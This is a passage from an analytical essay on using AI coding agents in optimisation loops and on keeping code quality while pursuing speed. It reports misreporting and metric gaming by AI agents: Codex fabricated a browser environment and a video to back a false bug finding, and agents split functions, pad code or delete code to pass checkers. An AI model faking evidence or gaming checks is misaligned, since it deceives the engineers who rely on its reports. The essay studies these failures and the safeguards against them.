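Large changes remain difficult for models even with precise instructions. The best model that Shi and colleagues tested completed 41.2% of its tasks, and agents that failed usually changed too few files. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a benchmark on which an agent succeeded at 39.4% of refactorings that combined several steps. It also cites *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark that covers improvements such as better error handling and documentation, on which at most 70% of valid attempts made the improvement and kept the program working. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) cites evidence that removing one code smell can create other problems.

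Most of these results come from models that are no longer the best available, so they probably underestimate what a team could achieve now. The evidence from the second half of 2026 is more limited. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had an agent fix everything that the reviewing agents had criticised. With Sonnet 5, this left the CodeHealth score unchanged in about half of the pull requests, lowered it in 136 and raised it in 95, although the agent had not been asked to raise the score. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but its tasks involve refactoring code to make it faster.

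*What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes one programmer's experience with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In one session, the agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines, and the programmer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. However, when asked to look hard at a difficult problem, the most capable setting of GPT-5.6 produced a good design, better than those from less sophisticated models. This experience supports the expectation that clean-up will improve, but it also suggests that models' ability to write code has improved faster than their ability to simplify it.

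### Automated maintenance at Meta

The best evidence that agents can do useful clean-up comes from Meta. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga et al., 2026) describes RACER, a system that looks for code worth improving, writes the change, checks it and sends it to an engineer for review. It works on a limited range of problems, such as unused code, compiler warnings and overly complex functions. Engineers have written more than 500 sets of instructions for it.

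The researchers measured how long engineers spent on each change, using software that tracks activity in their tools. An ordinary change is the baseline:

| Type of change | Engineer's time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary change | 100% |
| Clean-up by hand | 76% |
| Clean-up by RACER, which an engineer then modified | 34% |
| Clean-up by RACER, accepted without modification | 4% |

Meta kept between a third and a half of the time RACER saved, after subtracting the time spent building the system and the hours engineers spent using it. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the models and assumes that RACER's changes were worth as much as clean-ups by hand.

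To check that assumption, Mockus and colleagues looked at how long engineers later took to change the files. The time per change fell by about 18% after engineers cleaned up a file by hand, and by about 5% more than that after RACER cleaned one up. RACER's clean-ups therefore seem to have been at least as useful as people's. However, RACER may have picked files that were easier to improve. The comparison also didn't include files that nobody had cleaned up, so the 18% drop could have come from something else, such as better tools.

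The result partly supports deferral, because it suggests that agents can find and fix a backlog of problems in existing code. But RACER depends on Meta's extensive tests, quality data and review system, and it works on problems that an analyser can identify. A parser full of byte positions and character codes may contain no unused code and trigger no warnings. Every change also needed a human reviewer, and Mockus and colleagues describe a "wall of diffs", in which the agent produces changes faster than engineers can review them. A company that postpones all its clean-up for a year would face the same problem on a larger scale.

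### When the reason for a line is missing

A later model can read the code, but the code may not contain the reason someone wrote it that way. Storey (2026), whom Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite, calls such missing explanations "intent debt", to distinguish them from faults in the code itself. A more capable model is better at guessing the reason, but it can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down.

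Suppose every test of the fast `seconds` function uses an eight-character time. The last two lines then look unnecessary, and a model that deletes them will still pass all the tests. Or suppose the model notices that `12:3x:00` produces a time instead of an error. This could be an oversight, or another program might send damaged timestamps and rely on getting some answer. The model cannot tell which from the function and its tests.

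The same problem limits the comparison with assembly. A compiler can regenerate assembly because the source code defines exactly what the program should do. Tests and specifications are rarely so complete. For example, a model that rewrote Liquid's parser from the documentation would probably miss the odd handling of comparisons that shop themes depend on.

People who favour leaving the cleanup to later models can reply that a ratcheting run, with its commits and log, leaves better records than most programming does. A later model could also remove a strange line and run the tests and the benchmark, and if the program slowed down, the line was there for speed.

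A later model could remove a line and rerun the benchmark to find out why the line was there. That would recover many of the reasons, but mainly the ones connected with speed. A line whose removal doesn't change the result may still protect against an input that appears once a month. The optimisation log helps only if the agent recorded what it had assumed about the data, and many loops ask for only a score and a short description.

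Explanations, however, don't have to wait for the restructuring. An agent that has just written a fast path can state in a sentence which inputs the path expects and why the check is there. This takes almost no effort at the time, but a year later the information may be gone. Restructuring may get easier with later models, so the argument for delaying it is stronger than the argument for delaying explanations.

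### What a clean-up should optimise

If a team tells an agent to clean up code without defining success, the agent has to decide for itself when it has finished. Giving the agent a score can repeat the problem with the optimisation, where the score improved while unmeasured code quality got worse.

Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, ran into both problems with decompiled code, source code that a tool has reconstructed from a finished program. Such code usually works like the original but has meaningless names and a convoluted structure. With no score, their agent worked carefully on the first few functions and then began to write placeholders. They then kept only the edits that made the recompiled program more similar to the original. Similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read.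 In one function, the agent renamed a running total from `result` to `rax`, the name of a storage slot in the processor.

Archibald and Thijssen then combined several measures into one score, which required a similarity of at least 0.85 and otherwise depended on how familiar the code looked to a small language model, how simple its structure was, and how many style rules it broke. The score improved considerably on 210 small programs. But the researchers used the same score to guide the agent and to judge the result, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people find the code easier to read.

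Keeping only edits that raised the combined score did not give better results. The agent appeared to get stuck, because the score sometimes had to drop temporarily before a larger improvement. A clean-up loop that rejects every drop can therefore miss later improvements, just as a loop that optimises for speed can.

### Keeping the speed

A clean-up can also undo the optimisation. The version of `seconds` with the `two_digits` helper makes three extra function calls, which take time in Python and could cancel much of the time the fast version saved. Without information about why the code was written as one long expression, a later model might treat the helper as a pure improvement.

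The team can guard against this by running the benchmark after each clean-up and deciding in advance how much speed it will give up. Waiting for a better model can avoid that loss only if the code can still be made clearer without slowing it down. Otherwise, even the best model would have to choose between readability and speed, as jg-rp did with a tokenizer.

Some of these trade-offs may disappear as other tools change. A new compiler might copy a small helper into its caller automatically, so the clear version runs as fast as the obscure one. A new version of the programming language might make the special case pointless. In either case, the team would benefit from having waited, as long as someone checks whether the old optimisation still helps.

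### People who work with the code in the meantime

Until the clean-up happens, people may still have to review changes to the code, find faults in it and answer for what it does. In Latent Space's 2026 interview *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, Shopify's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, says that a good model now writes code with fewer bugs on average than a person does, but that more bugs can still reach production because models write so much more code. He says the company's main bottleneck is checking and deploying code. Obscure code would add to that work, unless models do the checking too.

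Shopify uses models for much of its review, and a model can also explain obscure code to an engineer, but it is hard to know when to believe the explanation. Luu once asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one, reported that a test had confirmed the finding, and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, the finding turned out to be false. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to make the failure appear. An engineer who can read the code can check such an explanation independently.

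Luu drew a different lesson and began to use agents more heavily, with much better testing. At Centaur, by Luu's rough estimate, 55% of the effort went into testing and 45% into development. Luu reports using such methods successfully on many kinds of software, and rejects the objection that they work only for processors. Thorough testing can replace much of the bug-catching that reviewers do. But most teams that run an optimisation loop test far less thoroughly than Centaur did, and Luu warns that with agents making hundreds of changes a day, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade".

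Tests also help less when the requirements change, because the old tests may no longer describe the right behaviour. Someone then has to understand the code or trust a model to rewrite it. In some industries, auditors need to inspect the code, and a promise that a future model will make it readable would not satisfy them.

### Which code can wait

The case for waiting is strongest for code that is disposable, isolated and well tested. A script for a one-off analysis may never need another edit. A small numerical routine with exact inputs and outputs is a good candidate for replacement, because a model can compare a rewrite with the old version on millions of random inputs. If the routine is isolated, a failed rewrite is also easy to reverse. Cleaning up such code straight after an optimisation run will often waste money.

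Shared code is different because the people who decide to wait for later models to clean it up may not be the ones who do the extra work in the meantime. A contributor whose change makes an open-source project faster but harder to understand gets the speed at once, while the maintainers spend extra minutes on every later edit. Even a little extra time per edit adds up, since many people edit the code and few know its history.

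For safety-critical code, a comparison in dollars per edit leaves out the main risk, which is that obscure code may make an engineer slightly more likely to overlook a fault in a medical device or a braking system. A cheaper clean-up next year would do little to make up for that. The team also needs to understand the program before it goes into use, so that work cannot wait for a better model.

Code can move from one of these groups to another without anyone deciding that it should. A script that an agent sped up for one afternoon's work may end up in a nightly job that three other teams rely on. By then, the person who ran the agent may have deleted the log.

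## Ways of keeping code quality in the loop

A team can make the acceptance rule account for code quality. The rule can limit how much quality an edit may lose, or it can add a quality score to the speed score so that clearer code can make up for a small slowdown. Both approaches depend on how well the team measures quality.

### Three acceptance rules

Suppose a team scores code quality from 0 to 100, and assume for now that the score is accurate. The rules below apply only to edits that pass the tests.

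```
speed only:          keep if time_saved > 0
speed with a limit:  keep if time_saved > 0 and quality_change >= -2
weighted score:      keep if time_saved + w * quality_change > 0
```

The weight `w` is the percentage of running time that the team would give up for one point of quality. An agent proposes four edits to the same program:

| Candidate edit | Running time saved | Change in quality |
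|---|---|---|
| Remove a repeated calculation | 6% | +2 |
| Add a fast path for common inputs | 10% | −5 |
| Unroll a loop | 1% | −2 |
| Split up a tangled function | −1% | +6 |

If the effects simply add up, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Edits kept | Total time saved | Total change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | Calculation, fast path, loop | 17% | −5 |
| Speed with a limit | Calculation, loop | 7% | 0 |
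| Weight 0.1 | Calculation, fast path, loop | 17% | −5 |
| Weight 0.3 | All four | 16% | +1 |
| Weight 1 | Calculation, fast path, function | 15% | +3 |
| Weight 3 | Calculation, function | 5% | +8 |

The limit works poorly here because it rejects the fast path, which saves the most time, and keeps the unrolled loop, which loses two points for a 1% gain. It also applies to each edit separately, so 90 edits that each lost two points would all pass.

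Limiting the total loss over the whole run prevents that, but then the order of the edits matters, because trivial edits early in a run can use up the allowed loss that a valuable edit needs later. Suppose quality may never fall more than four points below its starting value. If the agent proposes the edits in the order of the first table, the optimisation loop keeps the calculation and the fast path and saves 16%. If the agent unrolls the loop first and tries the fast path next, the fast path would take quality seven points below the start, so the optimisation loop rejects it and ends up saving only 7%.

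The weighted rule avoids this by accepting an edit that lowers quality only if it saves enough time per point lost. The fast path saves 2% per point and the unrolled loop 0.5%. Any weight between 0.5 and 2 keeps the same three edits, so the team needs only a rough idea of how much it values quality. With a weight of 1, running time falls by 15% instead of 17%, and quality rises by three points instead of falling by five. Speed can fall from one version to the next, because only the combined score has to rise.

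Weighting a quality in the score is a poor way to protect it if the team would never trade it away. Langfuse (2026), a company that makes tools for developers of AI applications, ran a loop that improved the written instructions an agent follows when it moves a customer's prompts into Langfuse. The score gave correctness a weight of 0.5 and completeness a weight of 0.3, so an edit that loses three points of correctness still raises the score if it gains more than five points of completeness. For most software, correctness should be a requirement enforced by tests. Readability is better suited to a weight because people do trade it for speed.

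### How large the weight has to be

The model of kept edits gives a rough estimate of how much weight quality needs in a long run. In the earlier example, an edit's effects on speed and quality had a correlation of −0.3. If the loop measures both effects in standard deviations and selects on speed plus *w* times quality, the covariance between that score and quality is −0.3 + *w*. This is zero at *w* = 0.3, so selection no longer lowers quality. The only remaining loss is the drift from slightly careless editing, which is about 9 units over 90 kept edits, compared with 31 before. The average speed gain per kept edit falls by only about 2%.

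That assumes a perfect measure of quality. If the measure has a correlation of only 0.3 with real quality and its errors are unrelated to speed, the weight must be 1 to have the same effect. The average speed gain per kept edit then falls by about 31%, because the loop is selecting largely on errors in the quality score. A team with a weak metric can still protect quality this way, but with smaller speed gains. If the agent finds edits that raise the metric but leave quality unchanged, the correlation drops further and no fixed weight is safe.

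### Asking the agent to value simplicity

The easiest approach is to let the agent judge the trade-off between code quality and the benchmark score. In `program.md`, Karpathy tells the agent that simpler is better, all else being equal, and that it should weigh the complexity an edit adds against the size of the improvement. He writes that an improvement of 0.001 in bits per byte is probably not worth 20 lines of hacky code, but that the agent should definitely keep the same improvement if it comes from deleting code. It should also keep a much simpler version that scores about the same as before.

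This rule doesn't specify a weight, so the agent has to choose one each time. The last example also conflicts with the step-by-step instructions in the same file, which tell the agent to reset the code if the score is equal or worse. An agent that followed those steps literally would discard a clean-up that left the score unchanged.

Karpathy published the rule without a comparison run that left it out, so its effect is unknown. The nearest test is in *SlopCodeBench*, where an anti-slop prompt made agents' code cleaner from the start but usually did not stop it from getting worse. A rule about simplicity may work better inside a loop, because the agent judges one small edit at a time and can compare the code before and after, although it is judging an edit it has just written.

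*KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a general-purpose coding assistant, uses instructions for the narrower purpose of getting diagnostic code removed. Its optimisation prompt lets the agent add such code to find where time is spent, and includes a reminder to remove it afterwards. The assistant's standing instructions also require its removal before the final commit. Leftover diagnostics are an unmeasured loss that can easily build up in a loop, and checking that they are gone is much easier than judging whether code is simple. The prompt also instructs the agent to record the ideas it used and the result of each, which preserves some of the reasons that a later clean-up would need.

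### Limits with a clear pass or fail

In 2026 the data scientist Max Woolf had agents write and speed up machine-learning software in Rust, a programming language known for speed and memory safety. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) includes his prompts. In an early one, he told Claude Opus 4.5 to continue until the code was as fast as possible. The agent adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped.

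The revised prompt was more exact. The agent first had to run the benchmarks on the unchanged code for a fixed baseline, then make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast. It could use any technique except `unsafe` code, a Rust feature that lets a programmer bypass some of the compiler's memory protections. It could change only the library, not the benchmarks. This prompt worked much better. Woolf reports a combined speed-up of 2 to 20 times over successive models, depending on the type of software.

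The ban on `unsafe` is a good example of a constraint that protects code quality. Woolf accepted that it might rule out the fastest code. A text search can find most violations, and an agent cannot satisfy the ban with a cosmetic change. The requirement that every benchmark improve prevents the agent from making the code faster on small datasets at the expense of large ones, or the reverse. However, the prompt does not limit how obscure the safe code may become.

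Woolf used the target of 1.2 as a minimum and told the agent to continue until it had run out of ideas. A team that needs a program to be 20% faster could use the same prompt without that last instruction, so that the agent stops at the target. This would leave less time for the obscure edits that come after the waste has gone.

Smith's file compressor had two pass-fail constraints. It had to meet the 300-second limit, and the decompressed file had to match the original exactly. Smith chose Rust partly because its type system would enforce some other rules, such as keeping the compressor's interface unchanged. After ten iterations, which cost about $4 each, Smith ran the result on new files to check whether the agent had tuned it to the old ones.

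These constraints worked, but they left the agent free in every other respect. The score was the total size of all compressed files divided by their total original size. Audio and video made up most of the bytes, so improvements there moved the score most, and the compressor also did best on those files against existing tools. Averaging each file's own ratio would have given small text files more influence. A codebase quality score that adds up complexity over all files has the same problem, because a large improvement in one file can hide added complexity in another.

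Smith suggests adding secondary measures such as code length and memory use to the score, or switching to a different target later. Smith also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who had an agent reduce the time to draw a frame from 88 milliseconds to 2 and the number of memory allocations from about 150,000 to 500. Hashimoto presented this as a warning. Both figures measure performance, and adding a second performance measure does not protect properties that neither one measures.

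Switching targets would mean running the loop for speed, then for clarity with a limit on slowdown, and then perhaps for speed again. This gives the loop a phase in which it can accept clean-ups because they make the code clearer. However, the agent could waste effort by undoing in one phase what it did in the last, unless each phase has a limit that protects the earlier gains.

### Agentic Algorithm Engineering

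Bader, Chhabra and colleagues (2026), at Heidelberg University and elsewhere, have built the most disciplined of these loops. In *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*, they applied it to VieCut, a program that several of them had already tuned extensively by hand. VieCut finds a network's minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits the network in two. Planners use such cuts to judge how easily a network could fail.

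Each pass through the loop has six steps:

1. The agent updates its picture of where the program spends its time.
2. It states a hypothesis of the form "changing X improves Y by roughly Z, because …".
3. It predicts the size of the effect and drops ideas that are not worth testing.
4. It makes the smallest change that tests the hypothesis, as a single commit.
5. It runs the benchmark.
6. It compares the result with the best so far and keeps or reverts the change.

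Before running the benchmark, the agent checks every change against correctness conditions that it derives from the code and that the user can add to. It may not alter the benchmark, the measurement method or the input data, or add dependencies on other software. A log records the hypothesis, result and outcome of each experiment, including the failures. Under a simplicity rule like Karpathy's, the agent should not keep a small improvement that adds much complexity.

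The stated hypothesis helps a later reader more than a commit message such as "faster queue" because it explains why the agent expected the change to work. The benchmark result next to it shows whether it did. If a new compiler or a new kind of data makes the reason obsolete, a maintainer can find the change and undo it.

Claude Opus 5 ran 44 experiments for about $350, and the loop accepted 23. To be accepted, a change had to reduce the geometric mean of the running times on 53 networks and still produce the same minimum cut on each one.

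| Networks | Speed-up on one processor thread | Speed-up on 32 threads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 taken from real web and social networks | 1.28× | 1.63× |
| 33 generated for a programming challenge | 6.26× | 127× |

The original program already suited the real networks, so the agent found less to improve there. Most of the generated networks are worst cases for VieCut's method, and the agent removed assumptions that did not hold for them. For example, VieCut kept a queue with one compartment for every value up to the size of the cut. On one network of 8,000 points with a very large cut, the queue alone took about 200 GiB of memory. The agent made the program switch to a different queue in such cases, which reduced the running time on that network from 215 seconds to 3.5. The change adds one condition, which can be explained in a sentence, and it seems a good trade under any reasonable weighting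 of code quality against speed.

Other accepted edits are harder to justify. One made the program 2.7% faster by adding a third kind of queue, for networks that fall between the cases suited to the existing two. Future maintainers will have to understand and test this extra data structure. The agent had been told not to keep small improvements that add much complexity, so it either judged the added complexity to be small or gave the rule little weight. Each experiment is a separate commit, so a maintainer could drop this one and keep the rest. The total speed-up on 32 threads, measured on the networks that every version could solve, would then fall from 21.5 times to about 21 times.

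Timing noise could have affected the result for the same edit, because the loop timed each network only once per experiment. Bader and colleagues reply that the average over the whole set is steadier than any single timing. For example, if each timing had an error of 5%, the difference between two averages over 53 networks would have an error of about 1%, so a gain of 2.7% would probably be real.

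Averages can also hide losses. On small networks, the agent removed a preliminary step that kept 31 of the 32 threads idle. This cut one network's time from 22.6 seconds to 0.58 but made a family of dense networks about 5% slower. The rule accepted the edit because the average improved. A rule that allowed no network to get slower would have rejected the edit, despite its overall speed-up of 1.47 times.

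A person read all 23 accepted patches to check that they were correct. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* treats both this review and the correctness conditions as necessary, because an agent that optimises running time alone "produces code that is fast but wrong". The review doesn't assess how easy the patches are to maintain, but it gives readability some indirect protection because a reviewer can't approve a patch they can't follow. The researchers tuned and measured the code on the same 53 networks and have not yet tested the speed-ups on others.

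Unlike the Liquid edits, this work has reached users. On 17 November 2026, Heidelberg University's algorithm group released a new version of VieCut, which it describes as 8.9 times faster with identical results. On the same day it released a new version of KaHIP, its program for dividing networks into balanced parts. KaHIP's main tool is now 3.9 times faster, and its solutions are as good as before. The group maintains both programs, so the people who accepted the agent's patches will also have to work with them.

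### When the agent pursues quality instead

If the goal omits code quality, an obvious remedy is to ask for it. *The highest quality codebase* (2025) describes giving an agent the same request 200 times, to improve the quality of an application. The code grew from 47,000 lines to 120,000, and the number of tests rose from 700 to 5,369.

That is an average of 365 extra lines and 23 extra tests per request. Some of the tests may be useful, since they make later edits safer. But the application now has two and a half times as much code to read and maintain, although nobody had asked for new features. The agent had no score to exploit, but its goal was vague and it had no condition under which it could answer that the code was good enough, so each request produced more changes. The result would have looked like progress on a common metric, tests per thousand lines, which tripled from about 15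 to 45.

Woolf had seen something similar in January 2025, after repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 3.5 to "write better code". The model made the program faster but also added what Woolf calls a ton of useless features. Woolf concluded that "better" was underspecified, so the later prompts set a numerical target and a list of limits.

The results of CodeQUEST, a system published in 2025, look more encouraging. GPT-4o grades a piece of code on ten aspects of quality, such as readability, efficiency and security, and summarises the problems. It then rewrites the code in response, and the cycle repeats. Over a set of Python and JavaScript examples, the average relative improvement in quality was 52.6%.

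In CodeQUEST, the same model wrote the code and awarded the grades that show this improvement. A model may give higher grades to code written the way it would write it, whether or not a person would find that code clearer. CodeQUEST's developers compared the grades with the results of three standard tools, including the Maintainability Index and a Python style checker, and found a meaningful correlation. This makes it less likely that the grades are arbitrary, but it does not show that people would find the new code easier to change, because the tools miss some of the same things the model does.

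The results from CodeQUEST and the 200 requests are compatible because the tasks differed. CodeQUEST worked on separate examples with a list of specific faults to fix, while the agent given the 200 requests worked on a whole application with an open-ended request. An agent fixing a specific fault can stop once it is fixed. But a long loop eventually runs out of real faults, and an agent that must still raise the score will look for changes that the grader rewards.

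### How agents respond to a quality metric

An agent can meet a complexity limit whether or not the change improves the code. Suppose a rule caps each function's cyclomatic complexity at 10, and one function has 11 branches and therefore scores 12. An agent can split it into two functions with five and six branches, which score 6 and 7. Both pass, but the program has as many branches as before, and a reader may now have to jump between two functions to follow them. The split is an improvement if each half does a separate job and has a clear name, but not if the agent simply cut the function in the middle, and the scores are the same in both cases.

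*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) gave coding agents reports on the complexity of their own code and how much of it the tests covered. The researchers also counted total branches to distinguish real simplification from splitting functions into smaller ones, which leaves that total unchanged. Agents respond to such reports. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek brought between 1% and 46% of its over-complex functions under the limit, depending on the feedback it received.

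Measuring branches per line creates another loophole, because an agent can lower the figure by adding lines. If a program has 100 branches in 1,000 lines and an agent adds 20 branches and 500 lines, the figure falls from 100 to 80 branches per thousand lines, although there is more code and more logic to understand. The researchers therefore report the changes in branches, lines and their ratio separately. An acceptance rule could do the same and treat an edit as simpler only if neither the branches nor the lines increased. That rule would be strict enough to reject the clean-up of `seconds` with its `two_digits` helper.

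Deleting the offending code is an even quicker way to satisfy a checker. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested agents on pull requests that broke a project's rules. An external checker reported the violations, and a further check detected code that the agent had removed instead of repairing. In an optimisation loop, deletion is harder to classify because removing needless code is often the best edit. The loop needs tests thorough enough to show whether anything depended on the deleted code. Without them, a rule that rewards short code could encourage an agent to delete the code for rare cases first, such as the last two lines of the fast `seconds` function.

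### Benchmarks that grade quality

Developers use benchmarks to compare coding models, and a benchmark that grades quality would give them a reason to produce models that write clearer code by default. Clearer default code would raise the average effect on quality, μ, in the model of kept edits, before any acceptance rule applies.

Most optimisation benchmarks do not measure code quality. GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite, for example, score correctness and speed. The general programming benchmarks SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI do measure aspects of quality.

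*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) classifies the faults in a patch by comparing it with the reference solution. Under its rubric, a patch is over-engineered if it adds classes, settings or layers of indirection that the reference doesn't need, or builds a general solution where a specific fix would do. This would catch much of what an agent is likely to add when someone asks it 200 times to improve code quality.

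A rule against unnecessary classes, settings and layers would miss most of the damage done by optimising for speed. The fast version of `seconds` adds none of these, but it is too compact, with three steps of reasoning folded into the constant 1933008. Agents tend to write too much when they pursue an undefined idea of quality and can write too little when they pursue speed, so a rule that corrects one tendency may encourage the other. A penalty on length would have restrained the growth that reached 120,000 lines, but it would also favour the obscure `seconds` over the version with a helper.

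An optimisation loop also has no reference solution, so a judge inside the loop has to compare each edit with the current code instead.

### Static metrics, model judges and human reviewers

| Judge | Cost of judging one edit | How an edit can pass without making the code clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Static metric, such as complexity or length | Almost nothing | Split functions, pack more into each line, add padding, delete comments |
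| Language model | Cents to a dollar or so | Use neat names and confident comments around a convoluted method |
| Human reviewer | Minutes of a person's time | Arrive in a large patch, or among too many patches to read closely |

Static metrics take little enough compute to run on every edit, and they are deterministic, so they add no noise to the acceptance rule. They are also the easiest to exploit, since an agent can work out exactly which change will improve the score. They work better as triggers for review than as optimisation targets. For instance, a loop might pause for review when a function exceeds a certain size, without rewarding the agent for keeping functions small.

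The share of deleted lines in a patch is another signal that is easy to compute, since it was higher in the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied than in the rejected ones. But a rule that rewarded deletion would soon stop being useful, because an agent can rewrite lines that didn't need to change, and each rewritten line counts as a deletion.

A model judge can detect an unexplained constant that no metric counts. It should be given the two versions of the code without being told which is new, and without the agent's description of the edit, which may make the edit sound better than it is. Its errors still accumulate over many edits. Wang and Barr's readability model picked the better version of damaged Python code 87.6% of the time. A judge that accurate would pass about six of 50 edits that each made the code worse. The loop also lets an agent resubmit a rejected edit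 with small variations, one of which may eventually pass.

*Fixed or Deleted?* gives an idea of what automatic checking costs. The figures include the checker and the agent's extra work in response to it:

| Model | Cost per change without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.91 | $1.73 |

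The check for deletions made up 13% to 42% of the added cost. When given the checker's findings, Sonnet 5.5 repaired the violations and left code that compiled in 90% of runs, for less than a fifth of what Fable 5.1 cost without the findings. The changes were known to contain violations, so checking ordinary edits might cost less. At these rates, checking 90 edits that had already passed the tests and the benchmark would add about $10 to $74 to a run, which is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

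Human reviewers are slower and, as the ratings of Java files showed, often disagree. But people will be among the code's readers, and a reviewer who has to maintain the code has a direct interest in understanding it. An agent also has little chance to learn how to satisfy a reviewer who looks only at the end of a run.

This suggests that if the loop selects on a static metric or a model's grade, a different judge outside the loop should examine a sample of the result, just as a holdout benchmark checks speed. Archibald and Thijssen's readability experiment had no such check. Telling the agent that a check exists may also help, as it did when Luu told FRE's agent about the holdout.

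The cost of human review depends mainly on how many edits the loop keeps. If a reviewer who costs $90 an hour spends ten minutes on each patch, reading the 23 accepted patches in the VieCut experiment would cost $345, about as much as the agent itself. Reading 90 patches would cost $1,350 and take two working days, and the later ones would probably get less attention. A team can reduce the number of patches to review by requiring a minimum gain before the loop keeps an edit. With a minimum of 3%, the loop would have left out VieCut's third queue, and nobody would have had to decide whether it was worth maintaining.
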